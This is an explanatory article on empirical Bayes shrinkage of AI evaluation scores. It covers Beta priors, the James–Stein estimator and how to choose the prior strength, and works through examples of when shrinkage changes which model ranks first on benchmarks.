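# Empirical Bayes shrinkage of AI evaluation scores: prior strength, ranking accuracy and the fair treatment of early results

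## Why adjust early scores toward an average?

Shrinkage is a statistical method for correcting scores based on few observations. It moves each score part of the way toward a common value, usually a group average, and scores with fewer observations move further. Statisticians developed the theory in the 1950s and 1960s, and websites that rank films or products have long used simple versions of it. People who evaluate AI systems can use the same method on their scores, which are often based on very unequal amounts of testing.

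Suppose one AI model answers 18 of 20 test items correctly, a success rate of 0.90, and another answers 430 of 500 correctly, a rate of 0.86. Which model is better?

An evaluator wants to know each model's true score, the success rate it would show over unlimited results of the same kind, but has only the raw score, s/n, where s is the number of successes and n the number of results. Raw scores are right on average, but any one of them may be off, and the standard error is the usual measure of how far. If the results are independent, the standard error for a model with true score p is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true score of 0.86, it is 0.078 with 20 results, 0.049 with 50 and 0.016 with 500. Halving the standard error takes four times as many results.

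The first model's lead of 0.04 is therefore about half a standard error on a 20-item test. A model with a true score of 0.86 would get 18 or more items right in about 45 percent of such tests, and a model with a true score of 0.80 would do so in about 21 percent. A chance difference of that size is much rarer over 500 items. A model with a true score of 0.90 would get 430 or fewer right in less than 1 percent of tests.

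Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate the standard error using the raw score instead. This works tolerably for scores in the middle of the range and badly for those near 0 or 1. A model that gets 20 out of 20 has an estimated standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its true score is certain. Shrinkage uses those 20 results but gives them less weight, whereas withholding scores until a model has answered several hundred items would discard some useful information.

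### The weighted rating

The film database IMDb had the same problem with its Top 250 chart, where a film with a handful of perfect tens would otherwise sit above *The Godfather*. For years it printed its remedy on the chart page. A copy of that text, which the programmer luckyshot (2013), in *Bayesian Rating algorythm*, saved on 29 September 2013, has the formula

weighted rating = (v ÷ (v + m)) × R + (m ÷ (v + m)) × C

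Here R is the film's average rating and v is its number of votes. At that time C, the mean vote across all films, was 7.0, and m, the minimum number of votes a film needed to enter the chart, was 25,000. A film with exactly 25,000 votes averaging 9.0 would score 8.0, halfway between 9.0 and 7.0. *The Shawshank Redemption*, at 9.3 from about three million ratings on IMDb's *Top 250 movies* page in 2025, would lose only 0.02 under the same formula.

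In July 2012 IMDb raised the chart's minimum from 3,000 votes to 25,000. Overthinking It's *IMDb Top 250 Movies List Analysis, 5th Edition* (2012) noted the change that October and complained that outsiders have little insight into the algorithm. In a notice reprinted in Uproxx's *Due To IMDb Policy Change, ‘The Dark Knight Rises’ Is The 10th …*, IMDb described the change as affecting only eligibility. That is hard to reconcile with a formula in which one constant sets both the minimum and the pull toward 7.0. If the constant had been 3,000 before, the film with 25,000 votes averaging 9.0 would have fallen from about 8.8 to 8.0. IMDb has since stopped publishing the formula, though the minimum of 25,000 remains.

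To carry the formula over to test scores, write n for the number of votes, k for IMDb's m, and m for IMDb's C. (The clash of letters is unfortunate; from here on m is always the value toward which scores move.) The average R times the number of votes n is simply the total, s, and the two fractions combine into

shrunken score = (km + s)/(k + n)

Here, m is the prior mean and k is the prior strength. The formula gives the same score as adding k imaginary results, with an average of m, to the real ones and calculating the success rate of the total. With m = 0.80 and k = 20, this adds 20 imaginary results, of which 16 are correct. The first model then has 34 successes in 40, or 0.850, and the second has 446 in 520, or 0.858.

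The shrunken score is a weighted average in which the raw score has weight n/(k + n) and the prior mean has the rest. With k = 20, the raw score's weight is 50 percent after 20 items, 71 percent after 50, and 96 percent after 500. With k = 0, the shrunken score equals the raw score. Platforms have chosen very different values of k. *Balancing Producer Fairness and Efficiency via Prior-Weighted Rating System Design* (Ma, Bernstein and colleagues, 2023) contrasts IMDb's former system, which put heavy weight on a fixed prior value, with Uber's, which used the plain average of a driver's ratings.

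### The Beta prior

Bayesian statistics justifies using the imaginary results. In this approach, we first describe what we believe about an unknown quantity, then revise that description as data come in. The first description is called the prior distribution, and the revised one is called the posterior distribution.

The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for a success rate. It is a family of curves over the values from 0 to 1, each set by two numbers, α and β. The curve's height at a possible true score q is proportional to q^(α − 1) × (1 − q)^(β − 1), and its mean is α/(α + β). α can be read as a number of imaginary successes and β as a number of imaginary failures, so a prior with mean m and k imaginary trials has α = km and β = k(1 − m). Ma and colleagues also call the sum α + β the prior's strength, because a larger sum concentrates the curve more tightly around its mean and means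 more ratings are needed to outweigh it.

If the true score is q, the chance of seeing s successes and n − s failures is proportional to q^s × (1 − q)^(n − s). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior, which has the same form, so the exponents add. The posterior is therefore also a Beta distribution, with α + s in place of α and β + n − s in place of β. Its mean is (α + s)/(α + β + n), which equals the shrunken score, (km + s)/(k + n).

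With m = 0.80 and k = 20, the prior is Beta(16, 4), which represents a belief that models of this kind have true scores around 0.80, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Eighteen successes and two failures update it to Beta(34, 6), with mean 0.850 and standard deviation 0.056. The second model ends at Beta(446, 74), with mean 0.858 and standard deviation 0.015. The posterior therefore gives both a score and a measure of the remaining uncertainty. Even after 20 successes out of 20, that uncertainty does not absurdly fall to zero, since the posterior is Beta(36, 4) and still has some width.

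This adjustment depends on how m and k are chosen. An evaluator who chooses them from experience or personal preference is doing ordinary Bayesian statistics, and a sceptic may fairly ask why anyone else should accept those choices.

### Learning the prior from the group

Empirical Bayes is an answer to the sceptic because, when there are many similar cases, the evaluator estimates the prior's mean and strength from the scores of the whole group.

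The name "empirical Bayes" comes from Herbert Robbins's 1956 paper *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*. The posterior mean is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error, but computing it requires the prior, which is unknown in most problems. Robbins considered a problem that recurs, with a new true value each time from the same unknown prior, and showed that past observations can be used in place of the prior.

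One of his cases is a test with a fixed number of items. Suppose many models have each answered 20 items, and consider those that got x of the first 19 right. Their average true score is (x + 1)/20, times the share of all models with x + 1 successes in 20, divided by the share with x successes in 19. Both shares can be counted from the results. The method needs no assumption about the prior's shape, but it bases each model's estimate on its score on 19 items instead of all 20. It also needs a very large number of models, because with a few dozen most of the counts would be zero or one. Assuming a Beta shape reduces the task to finding two numbers, which is why the assumption is popular where groups are small.

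Charles Stein came to shrinkage from another side. As Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, recount, Stein showed in 1955 that anyone estimating three or more averages from normally distributed data can improve on the practice of using each sample average for its own population, whatever the true values are. The improvement is in the total squared error over the whole set. Stein's result involved no prior at all, and it came as a shock. In 1961 he and his student Willard James published a specific formula. In the version that shrinks toward the group's own average, one multiplies each score's distance from that average by

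1 − (N − 3)σ²/S

where N is the number of cases (at least four), σ is the standard error of each score, and S is the sum of the squared distances. If the scores are spread about as widely as luck alone would spread them, the multiplier is near zero and they all move almost to the average. If they are spread much more widely, it is near one and they hardly move.

*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, the first chapter of Bradley Efron's *Large-Scale Inference*, presents this formula as the Bayesian estimate with its unknown part calculated from the data. This interpretation connects Stein's work to Robbins's.

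Statisticians were slow to use the discovery. John Tukey, one of the most respected among them, said at a meeting in 1972 that the gain would not exceed ten percent in practice. Efron and Morris (1975) responded with a baseball example in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*. They took 18 major league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and tried to predict their batting averages, the share of at-bats that end in a hit, over the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, because they expected the method to do worse with an extreme case.

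The average over all 18 players was 0.265, and the standard error of a single player's early average was 0.066. The efficient thing to do with such noisy numbers turned out to be to distrust them heavily. Six of the players, with the shrunken values from Efron's chapter:

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.294 | 0.346 |
| F. Robinson | 0.378 | 0.289 | 0.298 |
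| Johnstone | 0.333 | 0.280 | 0.222 |
| Santo | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.269 |
| Scott | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.303 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.247 | 0.316 |

Clemente's shrunken value corresponds to a prior mean of 0.265 and a prior strength of about 166, since (166 × 0.265 + 18)/(166 + 45) = 0.294. His own 45 at-bats counted for about a fifth of the estimate. Over all 18 players, the shrunken values had 28 percent of the total squared error of the raw ones. Efron and Morris used a transformed scale that evens out the variances, and got a total of 5.01 for the shrunken values and 17.56 for the raw ones. On that scale, the shrunken value was closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. Clemente was narrowly one of the three exceptions. On the original scale his two errors were nearly equal, with his early average 0.054 too high and his shrunken one 0.052 too low.

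Efron and Morris conceded that they had contrived the example, and 18 players in one season do not prove much about other data. But shrinkage reduced the error by far more than Tukey's ten percent. The "true" values were averages over each player's remaining at-bats, about 370 per player. The noise in those averages added to the error of both methods alike, which if anything made shrinkage look less effective than it was.

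Clemente's hits raise the forecast for Thurman Munson by raising the group average. Many readers find this hard to accept because the two men batted independently, but Clemente's record is evidence about what major league hitters are like, and Munson is one. The argument is only as strong as the case for grouping them together, and that case will need more care with AI models than with ballplayers.

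### Three uses of a score

An evaluator may use a score to estimate a model's ability, to rank models, or to make a decision about one of them. Robbins and Stein built their theory for estimation, and they measured success by squared error, averaged or summed over many cases. The total can be low even when the error for one case is large. Efron's chapter includes a simulation with ten true values, nine fairly close together and one far out. Shrinkage cut the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13, but the error for the outlying case rose from 1.08 to 2.04.

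A ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Shrinkage did not change the order of the ballplayers, because all 18 had the same number of at-bats and moved toward the same average by the same proportion. It can reverse an order only when the numbers of results differ. The two models from the beginning have different numbers of results, and with m = 0.80 and k = 20 the second moves slightly ahead. But under that prior, the chance that the first model has the higher true score is still only a little under one half, so 20 items are too few to show which is better.

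A decision about a single model also depends on how uncertain its score is. Suppose a company will use a model only if its true score is above 0.80. With the same prior, the two models have almost the same shrunken scores, 0.850 and 0.858, but the probability that the true score is above 0.80 is about 82 percent for the first and more than 99.9 percent for the second. If a wrong approval would be expensive, the company can approve the second model now but should test the first on more items.

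## How strong should the prior be if only accuracy matters?

The value k = 20 in the examples so far was arbitrary. An evaluator who cares only about accuracy can choose the k that minimizes the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the shrunken scores and the true ones. The best k depends mainly on how much the models' true scores differ.

### The best strength

Suppose the true scores of a group of models have mean m and variance V, and each model has n results. Let w be the raw score's weight, n/(k + n). Luck in the raw score adds w² times the sampling variance to the shrunken score's average squared error, and the bias from the pull toward m adds (1 − w)²V.

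A model with true score p has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n. The average of p² over the group is m² + V, so the average of p(1 − p) is m(1 − m) − V, and the mean squared error is

w² × (m(1 − m) − V)/n + (1 − w)² × V

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w/(1 − w) = nV/(m(1 − m) − V). But w/(1 − w) also equals n/k, so n cancels and

k = m(1 − m)/V − 1

The same k is therefore best for both lightly and heavily tested models, as long as the amount of testing is unrelated to how good the model is. The derivation uses only the mean and variance of the true scores, so the scores need not follow a Beta distribution. If they do, k equals α + β.

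With m = 0.70, a standard deviation of 10 points among the true scores (V = 0.01) gives k = 20. A standard deviation of 5 points gives 83, and one of 3 points gives about 232. The prior should be stronger when models are closely matched, because more of the observed difference between their scores is luck. The ballplayers' prior strength of about 166 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.034 in true batting averages.

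At the best k, the mean squared error is n/(k + n) times that of the raw scores. For a spread of 5 points, this is a reduction of 62 percent with 50 results per model and of 14 percent with 500. A wrong k gives up some of the gain. The typical errors below (square roots of the mean squared error) are for that spread and 50 results:

| Prior strength used | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 (raw scores) | 6.4 |
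| 20 | 4.8 |
| 83 (best) | 3.9 |
| 232 | 4.3 |
| unlimited (every model gets 0.70) | 5.0 |

Using half or twice the best k raises the mean squared error by only about 10 percent, so a rough value is good enough. In this case, even giving every model the same score is more accurate than using the raw scores, though it is useless for choosing between models.

### Estimating the spread

V has to come from the raw scores, which vary more than the true ones because luck adds to the differences. If each model's luck is independent of the others', the variance of the raw scores is on average V plus the average sampling variance. An evaluator can therefore estimate V by subtraction:

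estimated V = variance of raw scores − average sampling variance

For example, eight models with raw scores of 0.62, 0.66, 0.68, 0.70, 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.78 have a mean of 0.70. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.0168, and dividing by 7 gives a variance of 0.0024. We estimate the sampling variance by dividing the average of (s/n)(1 − s/n), which is 0.2079, by n. With 500 results per model, the sampling variance is 0.0004, so the estimated V is 0.0020 and k is about 105. With 50 results per model, the sampling variance is 0.0042, which is more than the variance of the raw scores, so the estimated V is −0.0018.

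A variance cannot be negative, so the usual practice is to replace such an estimate with zero. That makes k infinite and gives all eight models a score of 0.70. The same eight raw scores lead to very different treatment as n changes:

| Results per model | Estimated k | Weight on raw score | Score of the top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | infinite | 0 | 0.700 |
| 100 | 653 | 0.13 | 0.711 |
| 200 | 153 | 0.57 | 0.745 |
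| 500 | 105 | 0.83 | 0.766 |

The result at n = 50 makes sense because the scores vary less than chance alone would typically produce. On 50 items, eight models that all had a true score of 0.70 would typically have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, and these eight have one of 4.9. The scores are therefore no evidence of a real difference between the models, though they don't rule one out.

The estimate of k assumes that the models' sampling errors are independent. If all eight models answer the same items, an easy batch raises every score together without changing the gaps between them. Subtracting the full sampling variance then removes too much and makes the estimate of k too high.

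### Too few models

Eight scores give only a rough estimate of a variance. Even at n = 500, if the true scores follow a bell curve, a 95 percent interval for k in this example runs from about 21 to 330. The estimate of k also depends on the method. The James–Stein formula, which uses N − 3 where the usual variance has N − 1, gives the raw scores a weight of 0.88, equivalent to a k of about 71 instead of 105.

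The estimate of V is less reliable at n = 50. Suppose the true spread is 5 points, so that V is 0.0025 and the best k is 83. The standard error of the estimate from eight models is then about 0.0036, which is larger than V itself. The estimate would fall below zero in about a quarter of such groups, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that all eight models are equally accurate. More items make each model's score more precise, but a precise estimate of V also requires more models. Testing the eight models on 500 items each lowers the standard error to 0.0016, while testing 100 models on 50 items each lowers it to 0.0009 with a similar total number of answers.

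### A test on language models

The method should therefore do best when there are many groups, as there were in an early test on language models. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) estimated accuracy on each topic within a data set but did not rank models. Some topics had only about ten questions in the sample.

Their estimator shrinks each topic's raw score toward a regression's prediction for that topic, based on the wording of the questions, the language model's confidence in its answers, and the identity of the model and the task. The raw score has weight V/(V + σ²), where σ² is the topic's sampling variance and V is the variance of the true scores around their predictions. To estimate V, they averaged the squared gaps between raw scores and predictions, subtracted the average sampling variance, and set any negative result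 to zero. They fitted the regression on each half of the topics and used it to predict the other half, so that no score was used in its own prediction. If the regression predicted the same value for every topic, this would be essentially the same calculation as for the eight models.

They tested the estimates on four small open models, including Gemma-2b and Mistral-7B, using multiple-choice data sets with between 40 and more than 200 groups of questions. They drew a small sample from each data set, computed the estimates and compared them with the accuracy on the full data set, and they repeated this 1,000 times. On average, the empirical Bayes estimates had a mean squared error about 30 percent below that of the raw scores and 20 percent below that of the regression alone. When every topic had the same number of questions, the median reduction relative to the raw scores was 19 percent at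 10 questions, 16 percent at 20 and 14 percent at 50. At 50 questions, the regression alone had 52 percent more error than the raw scores, because its bias does not shrink as data accumulate.

The 95 percent intervals were about 20 percent narrower than those for raw scores. On most data sets they contained the true value at least 90 percent of the time, a little short of the intended 95 percent. The theory behind these intervals also guarantees coverage only on average over all topics, so the interval for any one topic may be less reliable.

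Shrinkage did slightly worse than the raw scores on one task, the BIG-bench questions where a model must produce an exact answer. The typical error was 4.0 points for the shrunken scores and 3.2 for the raw ones (mean squared errors of 0.0016 and 0.0010). The regression's typical error on this task was 14 points, so shrinkage pulled the scores toward poor predictions. On two other text-generation tasks, shrinkage beat both the raw scores and the regression.

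Fogliato and colleagues also found that empirical Bayes can struggle with few groups. In their experiments on tabular data, the regression alone did better than empirical Bayes on two data sets with fewer than ten groups each. They suggest that V and the regression may have been poorly estimated. Both methods still beat the raw scores. Their results are good evidence for shrinking many topic scores, but weaker evidence for shrinking the overall scores of eight models.

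### A prior on the spread

The subtraction method uses a single value of V, with no allowance for uncertainty about it. A full hierarchical model puts a prior on V, computes how plausible each value is given the scores, and averages the shrunken scores over all values of V, weighted by their plausibility.

In the example with n = 50, suppose the prior for the standard deviation of true scores is half-normal, the right half of a bell curve centred on zero. With a scale of 5 points, this prior makes spreads above 10 points unlikely. After seeing the eight scores, zero is still the most plausible spread, but 2 or 3 points is not much less plausible. Averaging over the possible spreads gives the raw scores a weight of about 15 percent, so the top model gets 0.71 and the bottom one 0.69. Doubling the scale to 10 points raises the weight to 19 percent. The choice of this second prior affects the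 answer, and experience with earlier versions can inform it, but either choice is more sensible than setting the spread to zero.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, provides software for hierarchical models of this kind, intended partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It works with log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which suit a bell curve better than success rates do because they can take any value. The paper's first example has 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimated accuracies are 0.47 for coding and 0.84 for reasoning, and the estimate of overall performance lies midway between them. A plain average over all answers would be about 0.78, because most of the questions were about reasoning.

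The example also shows how easy it is to choose too strong a prior on the spread. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative, but the one for differences between domains is half-normal with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2 points of accuracy for scores near 0.70. The two domains turned out to be 37 points apart. The thousands of answers in this example outweighed the prior, but with 20 answers per domain, the prior would have pulled the two estimates almost together.

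Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, keep the Beta prior but treat α and β as unknown. For an image benchmark, they give each an exponential prior with a mean of 10,000 to allow a wide range of values. However, this prior puts almost all its weight on small spreads. The chance that k is below 232, the value for a 3-point spread, is less than one in 3,000. Plenty of data can correct this, but the prior is not neutral for an evaluator with a few small tasks.

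Longjohn and colleagues' simulated comparison of two models needs even more caution. Both models get exactly half the questions right on two large tasks. On a third task with 200 questions, model A gets 100 right and model B gets 115, and their true scores are 0.50 and 0.525. A bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the observed results many times, leaves open which model is better. The hierarchical model correctly favours B, but that conclusion came from the prior. A was given a prior of about 2,000 successes and 2,000 failures, and B one of about 2,100 and 1,900, so B was ahead at 0.525 to 0.50 before either answered a question. If both had started with A's prior, B's score on the small task would have been 0.504, and its lead averaged over the three tasks would have been about 0.1 percentage points.

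Assuming a bell curve for ability is also questionable when there are only a few models, according to Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*. They instead estimate where a new model falls among six reference models. Before testing, they make the probability that it falls in each gap between neighbouring reference models proportional to the gap's width. With 20 questions, the most likely position had a probability of at least 65 percent for each of the five models they tested. With 10 or fewer, neighbouring positions were harder to tell apart. This method avoids estimating V from a handful of models, but it assumes that ability is spread evenly over the range.

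### More than one kind of noise

So far, the only noise considered has come from having a limited number of independent results. Tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, have other sources of noise. If an agent attempts each of 50 tasks ten times, the 500 results are not independent, and treating them as if they were can make k too low. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates the variation between runs of the same task from the variation between tasks. There may be too little data to separate them by simple subtraction. *DEPART* (2026), which divides up the variation in language models' scores across languages, uses a hierarchical model partly because many combinations of language and benchmark have only a single trial.

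Stability is another reason to use such models. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods, including a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters of results. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's.

The largest complication is the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 agent runs across nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. It used a hierarchical model with priors on the spreads because variance estimates from such patchy data are unstable, especially for scores near 0 or 1. It measured reliability as the share of score variance that reflects lasting differences. In the simple case of the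 eight models, that share is V/(V + sampling variance), which equals n/(k + n), the best weight for a raw score.

For a model combined with a particular scaffold, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 across the benchmarks. For the underlying model, whatever the scaffold, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. The lowest value was on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, where unlimited further tasks would raise reliability only to 0.153. An evaluator scoring the underlying model on that benchmark should therefore leave about 85 percent of the weight on the prior mean, however many tasks the model has done. As the number of tasks grows, the formula (km + s)/(k + n) gives almost all the weight to the raw score, which is right only if the true score is defined for a fixed scaffold.

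Hardy and colleagues also checked their estimates against four benchmarks they had left out. Agreement between their ranking and the outside rankings averaged 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of benchmark scores. Each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and the uncertainty is large. Some of the gain probably comes from correcting for which models used which scaffolds, rather than from shrinkage.

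### A badly chosen group

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried James–Stein shrinkage on an AI system's forecasts of future events, and it hardly helped. They grouped questions into clusters of about seven, putting each question with related ones such as its opposite, rival outcomes, and stricter or looser versions of the same event. They then shrank each forecast toward its cluster's average, estimating the noise from ten separate runs of the forecaster.

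This lowered the Brier score, the average squared distance between a forecast probability and the outcome, by 0.88 percent. A variant that estimated V by subtraction and replaced negative values with zero lowered it by 1.64 percent. Shrinking the log-odds raised it by 2.31 percent. Averaging the ten runs of each question lowered it by 6.57 percent.

Seven forecasts are too few for a good estimate of V, but the clusters were probably a bigger problem. If a cluster contains an event with a probability of 0.9 and its opposite, with a probability of 0.1, shrinkage moves two correct forecasts toward their average of 0.5, which is wrong for both. The formulas limit this error because a widely spread cluster has a large V, so its forecasts move only a little, but such small changes can't improve accuracy much either.

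## When does the prior change which model ranks first?

Shrinkage can make scores much more accurate without changing any model's rank. On many benchmarks, every model answers the same number of items. If the models also share a prior, the strength of that prior doesn't affect their order.

### Equally tested models

Take two models with s₁ and s₂ successes in n results each. The difference between their shrunken scores is

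(km + s₁)/(k + n) − (km + s₂)/(k + n) = (s₁ − s₂)/(k + n)

Because k + n is positive, the model with more successes stays ahead for every finite k. The prior mean m cancels out of the difference between the two scores, and a stronger prior narrows that difference. The models tie only if k is infinite, which gives every model the score m.

The ranking also stays the same if the evaluator gives each raw score x the weight V/(V + σ²) and estimates the sampling variance from that same score, as σ² = x(1 − x)/n. Two models with equal n can then get different weights, but a higher raw score still gives a higher shrunken score. This is because the slope of the shrunken score in x has the same sign as V + ((x − m)² + m(1 − m))/n, where m is the prior mean, and this expression is always positive.

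Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this result in *Don't Pass@k* for language models that answer each question several times. They use a uniform prior, the Beta prior with m = 0.5 and k = 2, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. If a model answers M questions N times each and gets S answers right in total, its posterior mean is (M + S)/(M(N + 2)). Only S differs between models, so ranking by posterior mean gives the same order as ranking by average accuracy, however small N is. The proof also covers answers with partial credit.

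Hariri and colleagues recommend the Bayesian score over pass@k, the chance that at least one of several answers is correct. On BrUMO'25, a set of competition mathematics problems, the order of eleven models settled after an average of about 27 trials per question with the Bayesian score and about 48 with pass@k. Plain accuracy gives the same order as the Bayesian score, so the order would have settled just as quickly with it, but the Bayesian score also provides a measure of uncertainty.

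Other ranking rules also give the same order when all models are tested equally. Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, show that if all scores have equally large, bell-shaped noise, ranking by posterior mean gives the same order as ranking by the probability of belonging to the top group. Laird and Louis (1989), in *Empirical Bayes Ranking Methods*, prove the same for expected rank, the average position a unit would have given the uncertainty about all the true values. Their proof requires the posteriors to be independent and ordered, meaning that the higher-ranked of any two units is more likely to exceed any given value. Beta posteriors with the same n and the same prior meet this condition. Under this condition, lower confidence bounds and probabilities of being best also follow the order of the raw scores.

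A significance test does not help with the choice either. Gu and Koenker describe a 1950 result by the statistician Bahadur about choosing the best of several populations whose averages are equally noisy. Among rules that treat the populations impartially, picking the highest average is best, whatever the true values are. Rules that first test for a difference, and spread the choice over several populations if they find none, do worse. An evaluator who must pick one of several equally tested models should therefore pick the one with the highest raw score, even if its lead is not statistically significant.

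That choice can still easily be wrong. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 ranking methods on 20 models, using four sets of 30 mathematics problems and 80 trials per problem. Depending on the set, between 19 and 34 of the other methods ranked the models in exactly the same order as accuracy did. But with only one trial per problem, the accuracy order on the hardest set had an average agreement of 0.79 with the order from all 80 trials, where 1 means the same order. A common prior could not have improved that agreement, because it would not have changed the order.

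### What changes the order

The shrunken score can also be written as

m + (s − nm)/(k + n)

The term s − nm is the model's surplus, the number of successes beyond what a model with a true score of m would average in n results. It is negative when the raw score is below m. With k = 0, the formula ranks models by raw score. As k grows, differences in n matter less in the denominator, and the ranking approaches the order of the surpluses. Two models therefore change places at some k only if one has the higher raw score and the other has the larger surplus.

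With m = 0.70, a model with 18 successes in 20 has a surplus of 4 over the expected 14, and one with 430 in 500 has a surplus of 80 over the expected 350. Their shrunken scores are equal when 4/(k + 20) = 80/(k + 500), which gives k ≈ 5.3. For larger k, the model with 500 results ranks higher.

The reverse happens below the prior mean. A model with 10 successes in 20 has a surplus of −4, and one with 275 in 500 has a surplus of −75. Their shrunken scores are equal at k = 500/71, or about 7.0, and the model with 20 results ranks higher when k is above that value.

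| Prior strength | 18/20 | 430/500 | 10/20 | 275/500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 5 | 0.860 | 0.858 | 0.540 | 0.551 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.567 | 0.553 |
| 20 | 0.800 | 0.854 | 0.600 | 0.556 |
| 83 | 0.739 | 0.837 | 0.661 | 0.571 |

A model with far fewer results than those it is ranked against can thus lose places if it did well and gain places if it did badly. The exact prior strength hardly matters in these two pairs, because both values of k calculated earlier (20 for a spread of 10 points and 83 for a spread of 5 points) are well above the crossing points.

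The prior mean matters more. With m = 0.80, the prior strength at which 18/20 and 430/500 change places rises from 5.3 to 14.3. If m is above about 0.858, the model with 20 results has both the higher raw score and the larger surplus, so it stays ahead at every prior strength. Two models on opposite sides of the prior mean also never change places.

Unequal noise can have the same effect as unequal n. Suppose two agents have 500 results each, but one attempted 500 different tasks and the other attempted 50 tasks ten times each, with each task giving the same outcome on every attempt. The repeated results carry only as much information as 50 independent ones. If the agent with 50 tasks has a raw score of 0.86 and the other has 0.84, their ranking reverses once k exceeds about 8. At k = 20, the agent with 50 tasks scores 0.814 and the other scores 0.835. An evaluator who entered n = 500 for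 both would not see this reversal.

Finally, the order can change if the models have different prior means. With equal n and k, the ranking follows s + km, so when k = 83, a prior mean that is 5 points higher has the same effect as about 4.2 extra successes. A model with 36 successes in 50 and a prior mean of 0.75 then gets 0.739, and ranks above one with 39 in 50 and a prior mean of 0.70, which gets 0.730. Model B won this way in the simulated comparison by Longjohn and colleagues. Hariri and colleagues also allow priors based on related models, and with these priors the Bayesian ranking can differ from the accuracy ranking.

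### Choosing the highest shrunken score

If the prior is right, a model's shrunken score is its expected true score given its results. Picking the model with the highest shrunken score therefore gives the highest expected true score for any set of results, so no other rule that uses the same information can do better on average across all possible results.

The argument works for unequal n, but only if the shrunken score equals the posterior mean, as it does under a Beta prior. The derivation of the best k doesn't require this. If a few models are far better than the rest, the formula pulls their scores down too much.

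A wrong k can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong model. Suppose k = 20 is right and m = 0.70. An evaluator who uses raw scores will choose a model with 18/20 over one with 430/500, though their expected true scores are 0.800 and 0.854. Now suppose the candidates have 19/20 and 400/500. With k = 20, their scores are 0.825 and 0.796, so the model with only 20 results is the better choice. An evaluator who uses k = 83 will get 0.749 and 0.786 and choose the other model, whose expected true score is 2.9 points lower.

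The average loss depends on how many models have few results. In the next table, ten models have 20 results each and ten have 500 each, and the correct prior strength is k = 20. The calculation assumes that true scores and luck both follow bell curves.

| Prior strength used | Share of choices that are thinly tested | Expected true score of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw scores) | 72% | 0.843 |
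| 20 (right) | 28% | 0.862 |
| 83 | 3% | 0.854 |
| very large | almost none | 0.851 |

Using raw scores loses 1.9 points because the top-ranked model was often just lucky. Using a prior about four times too strong loses 0.8 points because it ranks thinly tested models too low when they are the best. In this example, ignoring all ten thinly tested models would be better than ranking on raw scores. With only one model of each kind, using k = 0 or k = 83 loses only about a quarter of a point.

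### Other ways to rank

An evaluator might reasonably prefer a model that is very unlikely to be bad, or the one most likely to be the best, over the one with the highest expected true score. When some models have been tested more than others, these goals can lead to opposite rankings.

Suppose the leading candidates from a large group are one model with 18/20 and twenty models with 430/500 each. With m = 0.70 and k = 20, the rules compare them as follows:

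| Ranking rule | Model with 18/20 | Each model with 430/500 | Thinly tested model's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.900 | 0.860 | first |
| Shrunken score | 0.800 | 0.854 | last |
| Lower bound (5th percentile of the posterior) | 0.69 | 0.83 | last |
| Probability of being best | 8% | 5% | first |
| Expected rank | 17 | 11 | last |

The model with little test data is the most likely to be best because its posterior is wide. It has a modest chance of a true score near 0.90, and the other twenty models share the remaining probability of being best. It also has by far the largest chance of being the worst. Choosing it makes sense only if the goal is to pick the very best model and choosing a poor model is no worse than choosing a mediocre one.

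Ranking models by a lower bound favours those that have been heavily tested. Shrinkage has already moved a good score based on few results toward the mean, and the bound then subtracts more because the posterior is wide. For the models with 19/20 and 400/500, the lower bounds are about 0.72 and 0.77, so the model with 400/500 ranks higher, even though the model with 19/20 has about a 70 percent chance of being better. That may be acceptable if a bad model would do serious harm, but it makes the lower bound a poor way to find the better of the two.

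Laird and Louis show that as the uncertainty about a unit grows without limit, its expected rank among K units approaches (K + 1)/2, the middle of the table. Ranking by expected rank therefore tends to keep models with little test data away from both ends, as ranking by shrunken score does.

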